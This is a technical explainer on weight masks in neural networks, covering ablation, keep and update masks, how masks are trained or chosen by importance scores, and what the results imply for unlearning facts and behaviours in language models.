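# Weight masking: testing which parameters a capability needs, and what the results show about unlearning

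## What is a weight mask, and what does zeroing a weight test?

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs are good enough. A weight mask is a second list of the same length that contains only zeros and ones. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If the network then fails at one thing, such as recalling that a house is a building, but does everything else as well as before, the zeroed weights were involved in that one thing. Researchers use masks this way to study how trained models work. Some also hope to remove private or dangerous material from a language model by zeroing the weights that store it, which is one approach to unlearning.

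Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that the computation at one word can use earlier words. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position on its own. Both of these main parts are mostly matrices of weights. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, has 117 million weights.

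A model with weights θ computes f(x; θ) for an input x. A mask m is a vector of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, and the masked model is f(x; m⊙θ), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For example, the mask (0, 1, 1, 0) turns a row of weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) into (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0). A weight of zero adds nothing to the sum it belongs to, so masking a weight amounts to cutting one connection.

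One could also switch off whole neurons, the units that these connections join. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue for masking weights instead, because two computations can pass through the same unit and still use different weights. Zeroing weights one at a time, however, seldom gives an interpretable result. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automated search for explanations of when a single weight matters. The search succeeded for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one transformer trained to have mostly zero weights, and for 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary dense model. Masking experiments on ordinary models therefore zero sets of weights together.

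### Three kinds of mask

Papers use the word "mask" for three different operations, and each tests something different about a capability. A capability here is something the model can do or recall, as measured by a stated test.

| Mask | What it does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation mask | Sets the chosen weights to zero and leaves the rest alone | Does the capability need these weights? |
| Keep mask | Retains the chosen weights and zeros or resets the rest | Are these weights enough for it? |
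| Update mask | Lets training change only the chosen weights, and zeros none | Is it enough to train these weights? |

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of an ablation mask. They took small groups of related facts from WordNet, a lexical database, and gave each fact to GPT-2 small as a sentence to complete ("A house is a ..."). They then looked for weights that the model needed to complete those sentences but not others. They measured perplexity, which rises as the model becomes less confident in the right word. Zeroing about 1.4 percent of the weights they considered (those of the dense layers in the upper half of the network) raised average perplexity on the target facts from 162 to about 753. Perplexity on other facts and on ordinary text hardly changed. To check that the effect didn't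 come from simply damaging the model, they also zeroed the same number of weights at random. The random mask raised perplexity on the target facts by only 24, and it harmed the other facts more than the chosen mask did.

Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, modulo 100, and used keep masks to find weights that sufficed for the first pair. With only these weights, a recurrent network got the first sum right every time and the second 1 percent of the time, which is chance. Inverting the mask, which set exactly these weights to zero, changed the scores to 2 percent and 100 percent. The weights were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the first sum. A feedforward network still got the first sum right in 20 percent of cases after the inversion, which shows that the need for a set of weights can be a matter of degree even in a toy problem.

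An update mask controls which weights training can change. An ordinary training step subtracts from θ a small multiple of the gradient g, which points in the direction of increasing error. With an update mask, the step subtracts the same multiple of m⊙g instead, so weights with a zero in the mask keep their current values and still contribute to the output. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used such masks to write the personal details of invented people into chosen parts of two language models. They split the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. They therefore know which weights the new data could change, which nobody knows for the facts in an ordinary model.

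### Necessary, sufficient, and relative to what?

A set of weights is necessary for a capability if the model fails the test when those weights are set to zero and all the others keep their values. The set is sufficient if the model passes when those weights keep their values and all the others are zero. A set can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, suppose a network computes y = w₂ · (w₁ · x), with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and the test is whether it triples its input. Zeroing w₁ makes every output zero, so w₁ is necessary. It is not sufficient, because keeping w₁ and zeroing w₂ also makes every output zero.

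Weights can be necessary for a capability without being sufficient for it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights of several chat models sharply reduced the harmful answers that attackers could draw out of them. When the researchers kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. They therefore claim only that the weights are necessary, since writing a harmful answer also requires everything the model needs to write any text. Showing necessity alone isn't very informative, because zeroing a model's whole input layer would disable every capability it has. Experimenters therefore also require that other capabilities survive.

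Both properties depend on the test. Bayazit and colleagues chose their weights using one wording per fact, then tried 20 other wordings of the relations, and the masked model did just as badly on those. If it had done better, the weights would have been necessary for a sentence pattern and not for the fact. Orgad and colleagues found that their masked models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, so the zeroed weights were necessary for producing harmful answers but not for everything the models knew about harm.

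They also depend on what takes the place of the missing weights, and here zero is a choice with consequences. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on 13 classification tasks. They then looked for a small set of weights that would carry the new skill. Their keep mask γ retains the fine-tuned values inside the set and resets everything else to its value before fine-tuning:

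γ⊙θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ)⊙θ_pretrained.

With this reset, at most 0.01 percent of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered over 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. When the other weights were set to zero instead of their pretrained values, even sets that held as much as 90 percent of the weights showed no skill. The small set is therefore sufficient only when the rest of the model still works as a language model. The result also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, the small sets disappeared unless the researchers added a penalty on weight changes. Panigrahi and colleagues also used the same set as an update mask, retraining only those weights from their pretrained values. On a question-answering task, this reached 87.4 percent accuracy, compared with 84.7 for the reset model and 88.0 for full fine-tuning.

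Whether a weight is necessary also depends on the rest of the network. Suppose that y = a·x + b·x, with a and b both positive, and that the test is only whether a positive input gives a positive output. The model still passes if either weight is zeroed alone, so neither is necessary, although together they produce the entire output. An ablation mask can miss weights in this way whenever a network has another way to reach the same answer. Necessary weights may be easier to identify in models with very few nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits for simple tasks about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar quality. Those circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and removing them from the otherwise intact network severely impaired performance.

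### Unlearning, suppression and removal

Machine unlearning started as a problem about data. A developer has trained a model on a dataset D and must now take back some part of it, F, perhaps because a person has asked for the deletion of their records. F is the forget set, and everything else, R = D \ F, is the retain set. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have had by training on R from the start. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this formally. Training is partly random, so training on R yields a whole distribution of possible models, 𝓛(Θ_R). Unlearning is exact if the procedure's output Θ′ follows that same distribution, and approximate if

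Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ. The measure may compare weights or behaviour, but the reference is always the retrained model.

Work on language models uses these terms more loosely. For Boglioni and colleagues, the forget set holds prompts together with the answers that the model should stop giving, and the retain set holds harmless prompts whose answers should stay the same. Masking experiments fit this usage, since the mask should stop the model from giving the forget-set answers without changing its answers to the retain set. Yoon and colleagues would not call most of these experiments "unlearning", and they have a point. Bayazit and colleagues compared their masked GPT-2 with the original model, not with one trained without the facts in question. For a behaviour such as answering harmful requests, there is no agreed list of training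 documents to leave out when training such a comparison model.

Without a retrained model for comparison, a low score on the forget set can be mistaken for success. A model retrained without F might still answer some of those questions correctly from other things it knows, while a model that refuses every question scores zero and doesn't behave like any retrained model. The tests can also miss unlearning that removes too little. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. Blocking the questions in that dataset would satisfy the usual tests even if the model kept a general skill at mathematics that it gained from the data.

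Retraining is an imperfect ideal. It is often too expensive, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining acts only on identifiable pieces of data. A model that never saw a particular phone number may still produce it, because the model learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

Unlearning can suppress knowledge, so that the model still holds it but doesn't show it, or remove it, so that nothing is left to recover. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction between removing the influence of data from a model's parameters and keeping content out of its outputs, and they judge that most unlearning methods for generative models do the latter. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports a direct test of 12 unlearning methods in image classification. For most of the methods, steering the networks' internal features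 restored much of the supposedly forgotten information.

An ablation mask deletes weights, but it doesn't necessarily delete the knowledge the network used them to express. In the two-weight chain, the number 3 is stored in w₁. Zeroing w₂ makes the network output zero for every input but leaves w₁ unchanged, so setting w₂ back to 1 restores the original network. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar when a little further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. They concluded that their mask had disrupted the production of those answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, gives a more general reason to doubt that small masks remove knowledge. It says that true removal often requires changes to all of a model's parameters.

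### Where masking came from

Engineers first set weights to zero to save memory and computing time. This practice, called pruning, goes back at least to LeCun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* of 1990, and was meant to remove weights that a network could do without. Researchers use an ablation mask to find weights whose removal damages one capability but leaves the others intact. This is closer to neuroscience, and Orgad and colleagues compare their method to lesion studies, citing work as early as Scoville and Milner's 1957 paper on memory loss after brain surgery. If damage to one region removes one faculty and spares the others, that faculty depends on something in the region that the others don't need.

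Later work tested how much a mask could do by itself, without changes to the weights. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze a network trained to classify everyday photographs and trained one binary mask for each new task. On a dataset of bird species, the masked network had an error rate of 21.0 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for a copy of the network fine-tuned on the same dataset in the usual way. Each mask required one extra bit per weight. Removing the mask restored the original network, so performance on the original task could not suffer.

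Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, went further and masked networks that had never been trained. Their work followed the "lottery ticket" finding of Frankle and Carbin, who had trained a network, zeroed its smallest weights, reset the others to their random starting values, and found that the resulting smaller network trained well. Zhou and colleagues found that, at most levels of pruning, freezing the discarded weights at zero worked better than freezing them at their starting values. This was apparently because most of those weights had been moving toward zero during training, so zeroing them made part of the change that training would have made.

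Zhou and colleagues then skipped the retraining. An untrained network with random weights classifies handwritten digits with about 10 percent accuracy, the level expected by chance. Masks chosen by a simple rule, based on how the weights had moved in an earlier training run, raised the untrained network's accuracy to about 80 percent, and masks they trained directly raised it to 95.3 percent. When they also replaced each weight with a constant of the same sign and rescaled the remaining weights, accuracy reached 98.0 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for ordinary training. They called these masks "supermasks". Choosing which weights to keep can therefore produce most of a skill by itself, so when a search for a keep mask finds a subnetwork that performs well, that subnetwork was not necessarily doing the same job in the original model.

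## How is a mask learned by training?

Zhou and colleagues got their best supermasks by training the masks themselves. Training changes each number slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, a measure of error. A mask entry can't change slightly because it is either zero or one. Trying every mask is also infeasible, because n weights allow 2ⁿ masks, more than a million for only 20 weights. Researchers instead attach a trainable number, called a score, to each weight and turn the scores into a mask.

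### From scores to zeros and ones

The simplest way to turn a score l into a mask entry is the sigmoid function, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Scores of −3, 0 and 3 give entries of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Because the function is smooth, ordinary training can adjust the score. However, this produces a soft mask, whose entries can be values such as 0.3 and 0.8 that rescale the weights they multiply. Csordás and colleagues object that rescaling can change the function the network performs, in which case the mask no longer isolates something the network already did.

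Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted a smooth substitute that still produces exact zeros. Their aim was to prune a network while training it, so they trained the weights and the mask together. They began with a random mask, in which each entry has its own probability of being one. The average loss over such masks varies smoothly with the probabilities, but general-purpose estimates of its gradient are very noisy. Their alternative, the hard concrete distribution, draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each weight and computes

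s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + l) / T)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The first line adds noise to the score, and a low temperature T pushes s toward 0 or 1. The second line stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The stretch is adjustable, and these endpoints come from the paper's illustration. With them, any s below 1/12 becomes exactly zero and any s above 11/12 becomes exactly one. With l = 0 and T = 0.5, the mask entry z is exactly zero in 23 percent of draws and exactly one in another 23 percent. The remaining draws fall in between, and training uses these to determine which way to move the score.

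The other common remedy, the straight-through estimator, runs the network with a strictly binary entry but computes the gradient as if the entry had been soft:

b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_stop + s.

Here 1(s > 0.5) is one if s exceeds 0.5 and zero otherwise. The two copies of s cancel when the network computes its output, which leaves a zero or a one. Training treats the "stop" bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient, so only the last s contributes. Suppose that the score l is 0.4 and there is no noise. Then s is about 0.6 and the weight is on. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as the mask entry rises, training treats the loss as rising at a rate of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 as the score rises, so it lowers the score. Once the score drops below zero, the weight switches off.

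Louizos and colleagues point out that this gradient is biased because it ignores the jump from zero to one. Csordás and colleagues used the estimator anyway, with the same kind of noise on the scores. They argued that the errors don't build up, because each path a gradient takes through the network contains at most one such approximation. They also proved that b equals one with probability exactly σ(l) at any temperature, so a weight's score sets how often that weight appears in the masks drawn during training.

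### The masking loss

Bayazit and colleagues used the same estimator to look for weights that GPT-2 models need for particular facts. Their procedure is a good example of how to train an ablation mask:

1. Freeze all the weights and decide which of them the mask may zero.
2. Attach a score lᵢ to each of these weights, so that σ(lᵢ) is the probability of zeroing weight i.
3. Draw a binary mask from the scores, and run the masked model on the forget set, the retain set and some ordinary text.
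4. Compute the loss, adjust only the scores, and return to step 3. For GPT-2 small, this loop ran 40,000 times.
5. Zero every weight for which σ(lᵢ) exceeds 0.5, discard the scores, and test the result.

Step 1 affects how much the mask disrupts recall of other facts. When Bayazit and colleagues let the mask cover all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, average perplexity on facts outside the target set rose by 11.8, compared with 0.4 when they restricted the mask to the upper six layers. They suggest that all recall of facts depends on basic language processing in the lower layers.

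The loss in step 4 is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁L_forget + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_text + λ₄L_size.

The first three terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. L_forget compares the masked model's predictions on the target facts with a uniform distribution, in which every word in the vocabulary is equally likely. L_retain compares the masked model's predictions with the original model's on other facts, and L_text does the same on Wikipedia text. L_size is the average of σ(lᵢ), the expected share of weights that the mask zeroes. Bayazit and colleagues set the first three multipliers to 1.5, 1 and 1, and raised the fourth from 2 to 3 during the second half of training.

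They also trained masks with one term missing. The table gives the resulting changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small, averaged over three sets of target facts and two random seeds (a seed fixes the random draws made during training).

| Loss | Weights zeroed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 1.4% | +378 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Without L_forget | 0.5% | −7 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
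| Without L_retain | 0.2% | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |
| Without L_text | 0.8% | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the retain term, the search found a much smaller mask with a much larger effect, but that mask disabled factual recall in general. Perplexity on ordinary text barely changed, so testing on ordinary text alone would have missed the damage. The retain set has to resemble the forget set closely enough to rule out masks like this. Without the size term, the mask stayed at its starting size.

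The forget term can take other forms. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimising log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the right answer. This loss has no lower limit, so the search can keep reducing it by making an improbable answer even less probable. Minimising −log(1 − p) avoids this problem because the loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. Gradient ascent pushes down the answer's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, with strength 1 − p, while the alternative pushes with strength p. When p has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes with strength 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the alternative.

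In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) chose the log(1 − p) loss to make language models forget which sport various athletes play. They found it more stable, with fewer side effects, and note that gradient ascent encourages lower probabilities than a model that had never learned the fact would give. The uniform target has a similar flaw because it makes every word in the vocabulary equally likely, while a model that had never learned what a house is would still predict a noun after "A house is a".

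An L0 penalty adds the same amount for every nonzero entry, while an L1 penalty adds an amount proportional to each entry's size. Applied to a network's weights, L1 shrinks the large, useful weights along with the rest. L0 doesn't, which is why Louizos and colleagues preferred it. For masks over frozen weights, the kind of mask determines which penalty the sum of the σ(lᵢ) gives. With a soft mask, it is an L1 penalty, and a search can halve the penalty on a thousand entries by moving them from 0.2 to 0.1 without determining which weights to keep. With binary masks drawn at random, it is the expected number of ones, which is the expected L0 penalty. For the hard concrete distribution with the settings above, the expected L0 penalty is instead the sum of σ(lᵢ + T log 11), because each term is the probability that entry i is not exactly zero.

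Csordás and colleagues penalised the sum of the scores themselves, which pushes every score down with constant force. A sigmoid penalty pushes less on scores that are far from zero.

### Modules, skills and facts

Csordás and colleagues developed their method to find out whether networks reuse their parts. In the double-addition task, where one network adds two pairs of numbers, they found that the two sums shared few weights, although the operation was the same. To check that the method could detect sharing, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the two sums equivalent for the layers in between. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

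In another task, the network either added or multiplied a single pair of numbers, depending on an instruction in the input. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two operations shared most in the input and output layers, and in the recurrent network they couldn't be separated. Zeroing the weights of the addition mask there cut accuracy to 2 percent on addition and 6 percent on multiplication. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on whether two operations use the same inputs and outputs than on whether the operations are similar.

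They found separable weights in image classifiers too. They trained one keep mask on all ten classes of a standard image dataset, and ten further masks on nine classes each. The size penalty removed weights that the other nine classes did not need, though no term in the loss rewarded damage to the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small network and by almost 100 percent in a 110-layer network, with little change for the other classes. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

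Csordás and colleagues checked whether their masks had built new solutions, as supermasks do, by applying them to only the early or only the late layers and leaving the others intact. If a mask had built a new solution, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double-addition task. They suspected that this network had several parallel ways to compute the answer. They also point out that their networks were already trained, which leaves less room for unrelated solutions than there is in the random networks where Zhou and colleagues found supermasks.

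Panigrahi and colleagues trained a mask for a different purpose, to find which of the changes made by fine-tuning carry the new skill. Their keep mask γ grafts the fine-tuned values of a few weights onto the pretrained model. The loss was the error on the task alone. To keep γ small, they started from the 0.001 percent of weights that had moved furthest during fine-tuning. They then trained soft scores that could add weights to this set or drop them, and stopped after 100 steps. At small sizes, the trained sets did much better than sets of the same size chosen by movement alone.

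On tasks with a single input sentence, the grafted models averaged 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for the fully fine-tuned models. On tasks that compare two sentences, they averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 84.3. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was much smaller in the grafted models, at 2.5 points compared with 7.5 on the single-sentence tasks and 3.6 compared with 13.2 on the two-sentence tasks. Most of the changes made by fine-tuning therefore added little accuracy but much misplaced confidence. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on several tasks together, the sets of parameters selected for different tasks barely overlapped, and where they did, the tasks tended to be similar.

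Training only a model's bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its output) works almost as well as training all the weights. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the bias terms from an ordinarily fine-tuned model onto the pretrained one, the resulting model did not have the skill. An update mask can therefore select weights that are able to learn a skill but are not the ones ordinary training uses for it.

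Bayazit and colleagues applied the same kind of sufficiency objective to facts, training a mask to find weights in GPT-2 small that could express the target facts by themselves. The mask selected only 0.2 percent of the weights. Zeroing them raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts, but also by 83.5 on other facts. The selected weights could produce the target facts but were not specific to them, so the main experiments searched for necessary weights directly.

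In those experiments, masking whole neurons worked less well than masking single weights. The neuron masks zeroed almost 5 percent of the weights and raised perplexity on the target facts by 716, compared with 591 for the weight masks. But they also raised perplexity on other facts by 22, while zeroing as many neurons at random raised it by 8. The method also worked on larger models. On three sets of target facts, weight masks raised average perplexity by 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 536 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the XL model, random masks of the same size raised it by less than 2. Guo and colleagues later trained masks on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare the sizes of different edits.

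### Masks over components

More recent work, called parameter decomposition, trains masks over larger pieces of a weight matrix. It splits each matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, called components, and looks for a split in which the model needs only a few components for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms because training encodes them there. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, kept a fixed number of the components that seemed to matter most on each batch of examples. Its successor learns how many components the model needs for each input.

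*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out that successor. Each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to the output. A learned function gives each component an importance G between 0 and 1 for the current input. The training then draws a random number R between 0 and 1 and multiplies the component by

M = G + (1 − G)R.

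A component with importance 1 always stays fully on. A component with importance 0 can take any strength, and one with importance 0.3 varies between 0.3 and 1. One part of the loss trains the components to add up to the original weights. Two more parts train the model to give its original output under these random masks, one with all layers masked together and the other with one layer masked at a time. The last part pushes the importances down. A low loss therefore requires components that can be weakened by any amount, in any combination, without changing the output. This is a stricter test of irrelevance than a single mask, which only has to preserve the output for one combination.

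These masks also differ from the earlier ones because they depend on the input. An ablation mask for a capability is one fixed set of weights, while a decomposition gives a new set of active components for each sentence. To disable a capability, someone would still have to find components that are necessary for the forget set but not for other text. The method is no longer limited to toy networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes training decompositions of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The training used 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and between 24,576 and 36,864 components, of which 32 were active on average.

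### How the search can go wrong

During training the network runs with many random masks, but afterwards it runs with one, made by thresholding the keep probabilities. Csordás and colleagues found that most of these probabilities end up close to zero or one, which makes the threshold harmless. One exception was a network that translated simple commands into actions. Its word representations were larger than the task required, so many sets of input weights could do the same job, and each appeared in the random masks with low probability. Thresholding then deleted the entire connection between the input and the next layer. For example, if any one of ten interchangeable weights is enough and the mask keeps each with probability 0.3, then 97 percent of random masks include at least one of them, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten. Csordás and colleagues solved the problem by shrinking the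 word representations, but redundancy is harder to remove from a large pretrained model, so the thresholded mask needs to be tested separately.

The strength of the size penalty also affects the conclusions. A keep mask loses weights the task needs if the penalty is too strong, and retains weights it doesn't need if the penalty is too weak, which can make two tasks seem to share more weights than they do. To set the penalty, Csordás and colleagues recommend first training a mask on the network's full original task and raising the penalty until performance begins to drop. They then lower it slightly until the masked network recovers, for example, 95 percent of its original performance.

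For an ablation mask, the balance between the loss terms can greatly change the result. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on two sets of target facts with a single seed. When they set the multiplier on the ordinary-text term to three times each of the others, perplexity on the target facts rose by an average of 17. When they did the same for the forget term instead, it rose by 12,516, with no more harm to other facts. A weak effect may therefore reflect a poor choice of multipliers, so it isn't good evidence that a model's facts are hard to separate.

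The mask that training finds also depends on the random seed. For one set of facts in GPT-2 medium, a mask trained with one seed raised perplexity by 282, while a mask trained with another lowered it by 2.5, so the second search had failed. Even successful masks for the same facts had little in common. When Bayazit and colleagues compared three masks for GPT-2 small, each trained with a different seed, only about 3.7 percent of the weights that appeared in any of the masks appeared in all three. This was still far more than chance, since three masks of that size drawn uniformly at random would share about 0.005 percent. But masks for three different sets of facts, trained with the same seed, overlapped about as much, which suggests that the shared weights had little to do with the particular facts.

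Zeroing only the weights shared by all three seeds' masks raised perplexity on the target facts by 8, compared with an average of 379 for the individual masks. Zeroing every weight that appeared in any of the three raised it by 1,984, but also raised perplexity on other facts by 45. Masks were much more stable in small image classifiers, where Csordás and colleagues found a 93 percent overlap between keep masks trained twice for the same pair of classes. They expected less overlap in networks that have several ways to do the same thing, and such redundancy is one possible explanation for the GPT-2 results.

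A mask can also overfit, so that it works on little beyond the prompts used to train it. This is a real danger when the forget set is tiny, as with the WordNet sets, which held between 11 and 19 facts each while the mask had tens of millions of scores to adjust. Bayazit and colleagues' test with 20 other wordings offers only limited reassurance. Perplexity on three sets of target facts rose by between 492 and 916, comparable to the effect on the original wordings. But the intact model was already bad at the new wordings, with an average perplexity of 3,231 on the target facts, so the relative increase was fairly small.

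A test on a separate task gives better evidence. Bayazit and colleagues trained a mask on the facts behind 363 multiple-choice questions, zeroed those weights in GPT-2 small, and then trained the model to answer questions of this kind. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points lower than for the intact model. With a random mask of the same size, it was 3.2 points lower. When they trained the whole model, which could give the zeroed weights new values, the drop shrank to 3.6 points. They also split the questions in half and trained a separate mask for each half. Accuracy averaged 3.6 points lower on the half a mask targeted than on the other, so some of the damage was specific to the chosen facts.

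## How are weights chosen by an importance score?

Training a mask means running the model thousands of times for each new forget set. Giving every weight an importance score takes less compute. The score estimates how much a loss would change if that weight were zero, and the mask zeroes the weights with the highest scores.

The most direct way to get such a number is to zero one weight, measure the loss, restore the weight and move on to the next. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) treats this as the ideal, or "oracle", criterion, but it requires evaluating the model on the dataset once per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, at one second per evaluation, that would take about 250 years. Practical scores therefore estimate each weight's effect, for all the weights at once.

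### The first-order score

Let g be the gradient of the loss L for one weight w, so that a tiny increase ε in w changes the loss by about g·ε. Zeroing the weight changes it by −w. If the slope stayed the same all the way to zero, the loss would change by

L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w·g.

With w = 0.5 and g = −0.8, the score w·g is −0.4 and the predicted change is an increase of 0.4. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in ordinary training, gives g for every weight in one forward and one backward pass. Scoring the whole model on a batch of examples therefore takes about as much compute as one training step.

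Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, derived the same quantity from the mask. They multiplied each weight w by a mask entry c, set to 1, and calculated the slope of the loss with respect to c, which is w·g. Their score is |w·g| divided by the sum of |w·g| over all the weights. The division doesn't change the ranking.

Lee and colleagues ignored the sign because they wanted to prune networks before training, when a connection with a strong effect in either direction is worth keeping because training can still adjust it. In a trained model, the sign is informative. Orgad and colleagues averaged w·g over pairs of harmful requests and answers, using the model's loss on the answer. Zeroing a weight with a negative score should make the harmful answer less likely, and zeroing one with a positive score should make it more likely. An absolute score would mix the two groups. When Orgad and colleagues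 zeroed the weights with the most positive scores, the model refused fewer requests, as expected from the sign.

Scores for the retain set were absolute values, because a weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks is worth protecting whichever way the effect goes, and the sign was considered too noisy to rely on for this purpose. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged across examples. A weight that scores 0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another averages zero, although it matters for both.

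### Where the estimate fails

The slope usually changes on the way to zero. A better estimate adds a term for the curvature h, the rate at which the slope itself changes:

L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w·g + ½w²h.

Suppose that w = 0.5, g = 0 and h = 4. The first-order score is 0, but the loss rises by ½ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. The score can also have the wrong sign. With g = 0.8 and the same curvature, it predicts that the loss will fall by 0.4, while the curvature term adds 0.5, so the loss actually rises by 0.1. (Both results are exact if the curvature is constant.)

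Gradients are often small in trained models, since training ends near a minimum, where the average gradient over the training data is close to zero. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, assume that this average is exactly zero. The average over a forget set need not be zero, because gradients from the rest of the training data can cancel it out. But the gradient is small on any example where the model gives the correct answer a high probability, p. The gradient at that answer's logit has magnitude 1 − p, so an example with p = 0.99 counts for about a fiftieth as much as one with p = 0.5. The average score therefore depends mostly on the examples with the lowest p.

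Scores for single weights also miss interactions between weights that the mask zeroes together. Suppose that a network's output is a + b, with a = b = 0.5, and that the loss is (a + b − 1)². Zeroing either weight raises the loss by 0.25, but zeroing both raises it by 1. If instead a = 1, b = −1 and the loss is (a + b)², zeroing either weight raises the loss by 1 and zeroing both changes nothing. For a whole set of weights, the second-order estimate is

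−Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼhᵢⱼ,

where hᵢⱼ measures how the slope for one weight depends on another. *Optimal Brain Damage* ranked weights by ½w²h and dropped the terms that link different weights. A successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, included them, but for GPT-2 small the full table of hᵢⱼ would have about 14 quadrillion entries.

Bao and colleagues made the problem smaller by scoring attention heads and MLP neurons instead of single weights. BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, has only about 37,000 heads and neurons. They first selected the units with the best individual scores, then used estimated interactions within each layer to swap some of them for unselected units. They used this search to choose an update mask, but it could also be used to choose units to zero.

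It is also unclear how well first-order scores predict the final performance of a pruned network. In image-classification tests, *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.046, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.39), between the scores of the pruned weights and final test accuracy. Choosing weights by magnitude did no better, with a correlation of −0.006. First-order scores estimate the immediate rise in loss rather than final accuracy, so this result is stronger evidence against using them for compression than against using them to find weights to ablate.

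### How the main scores differ

Several other scores are in use, and they are easiest to compare on a single weight. Suppose a weight w takes an input x from one unit and adds w·x to another unit's output y, and d is the rate at which the loss changes as y increases. The weight's gradient is then g = x·d. The table uses w = 0.5, x = 2, d = −0.4 and y = 3, so the gradient is again −0.8.

| Score | Formula for one input | Value | Needs gradients? |
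|---|---|---|---|
| Signed first-order | w·x·d | −0.4 | Yes |
| SNIP, before normalising | ∣w·x·d∣ | 0.4 | Yes |
| Diagonal Fisher | (x·d)² | 0.64 | Yes |
| Wanda | ∣w∣·∣x∣ | 1 | No |
| Activation relevance | x·y | 6 | No |

The values are on different scales, so only the ranking that each score gives to a model's weights matters.

The diagonal Fisher score is the average of g² over a set of examples. Squaring prevents cancellation, so gradients of 0.8 and −0.8 give a score of 0.64 instead of zero. Near a minimum, the score also approximates the curvature h. However, it leaves out the size of the weight, so a weight of 0.001 can have a very large Fisher score even though zeroing it would hardly change anything.

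Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, used this score to make image classifiers forget part of their training data. They point out that zeroing every weight with a nonzero score on the forget set would ruin the model, since most weights probably qualify. Their method therefore selects a weight only if

F_forget > α·F_all,

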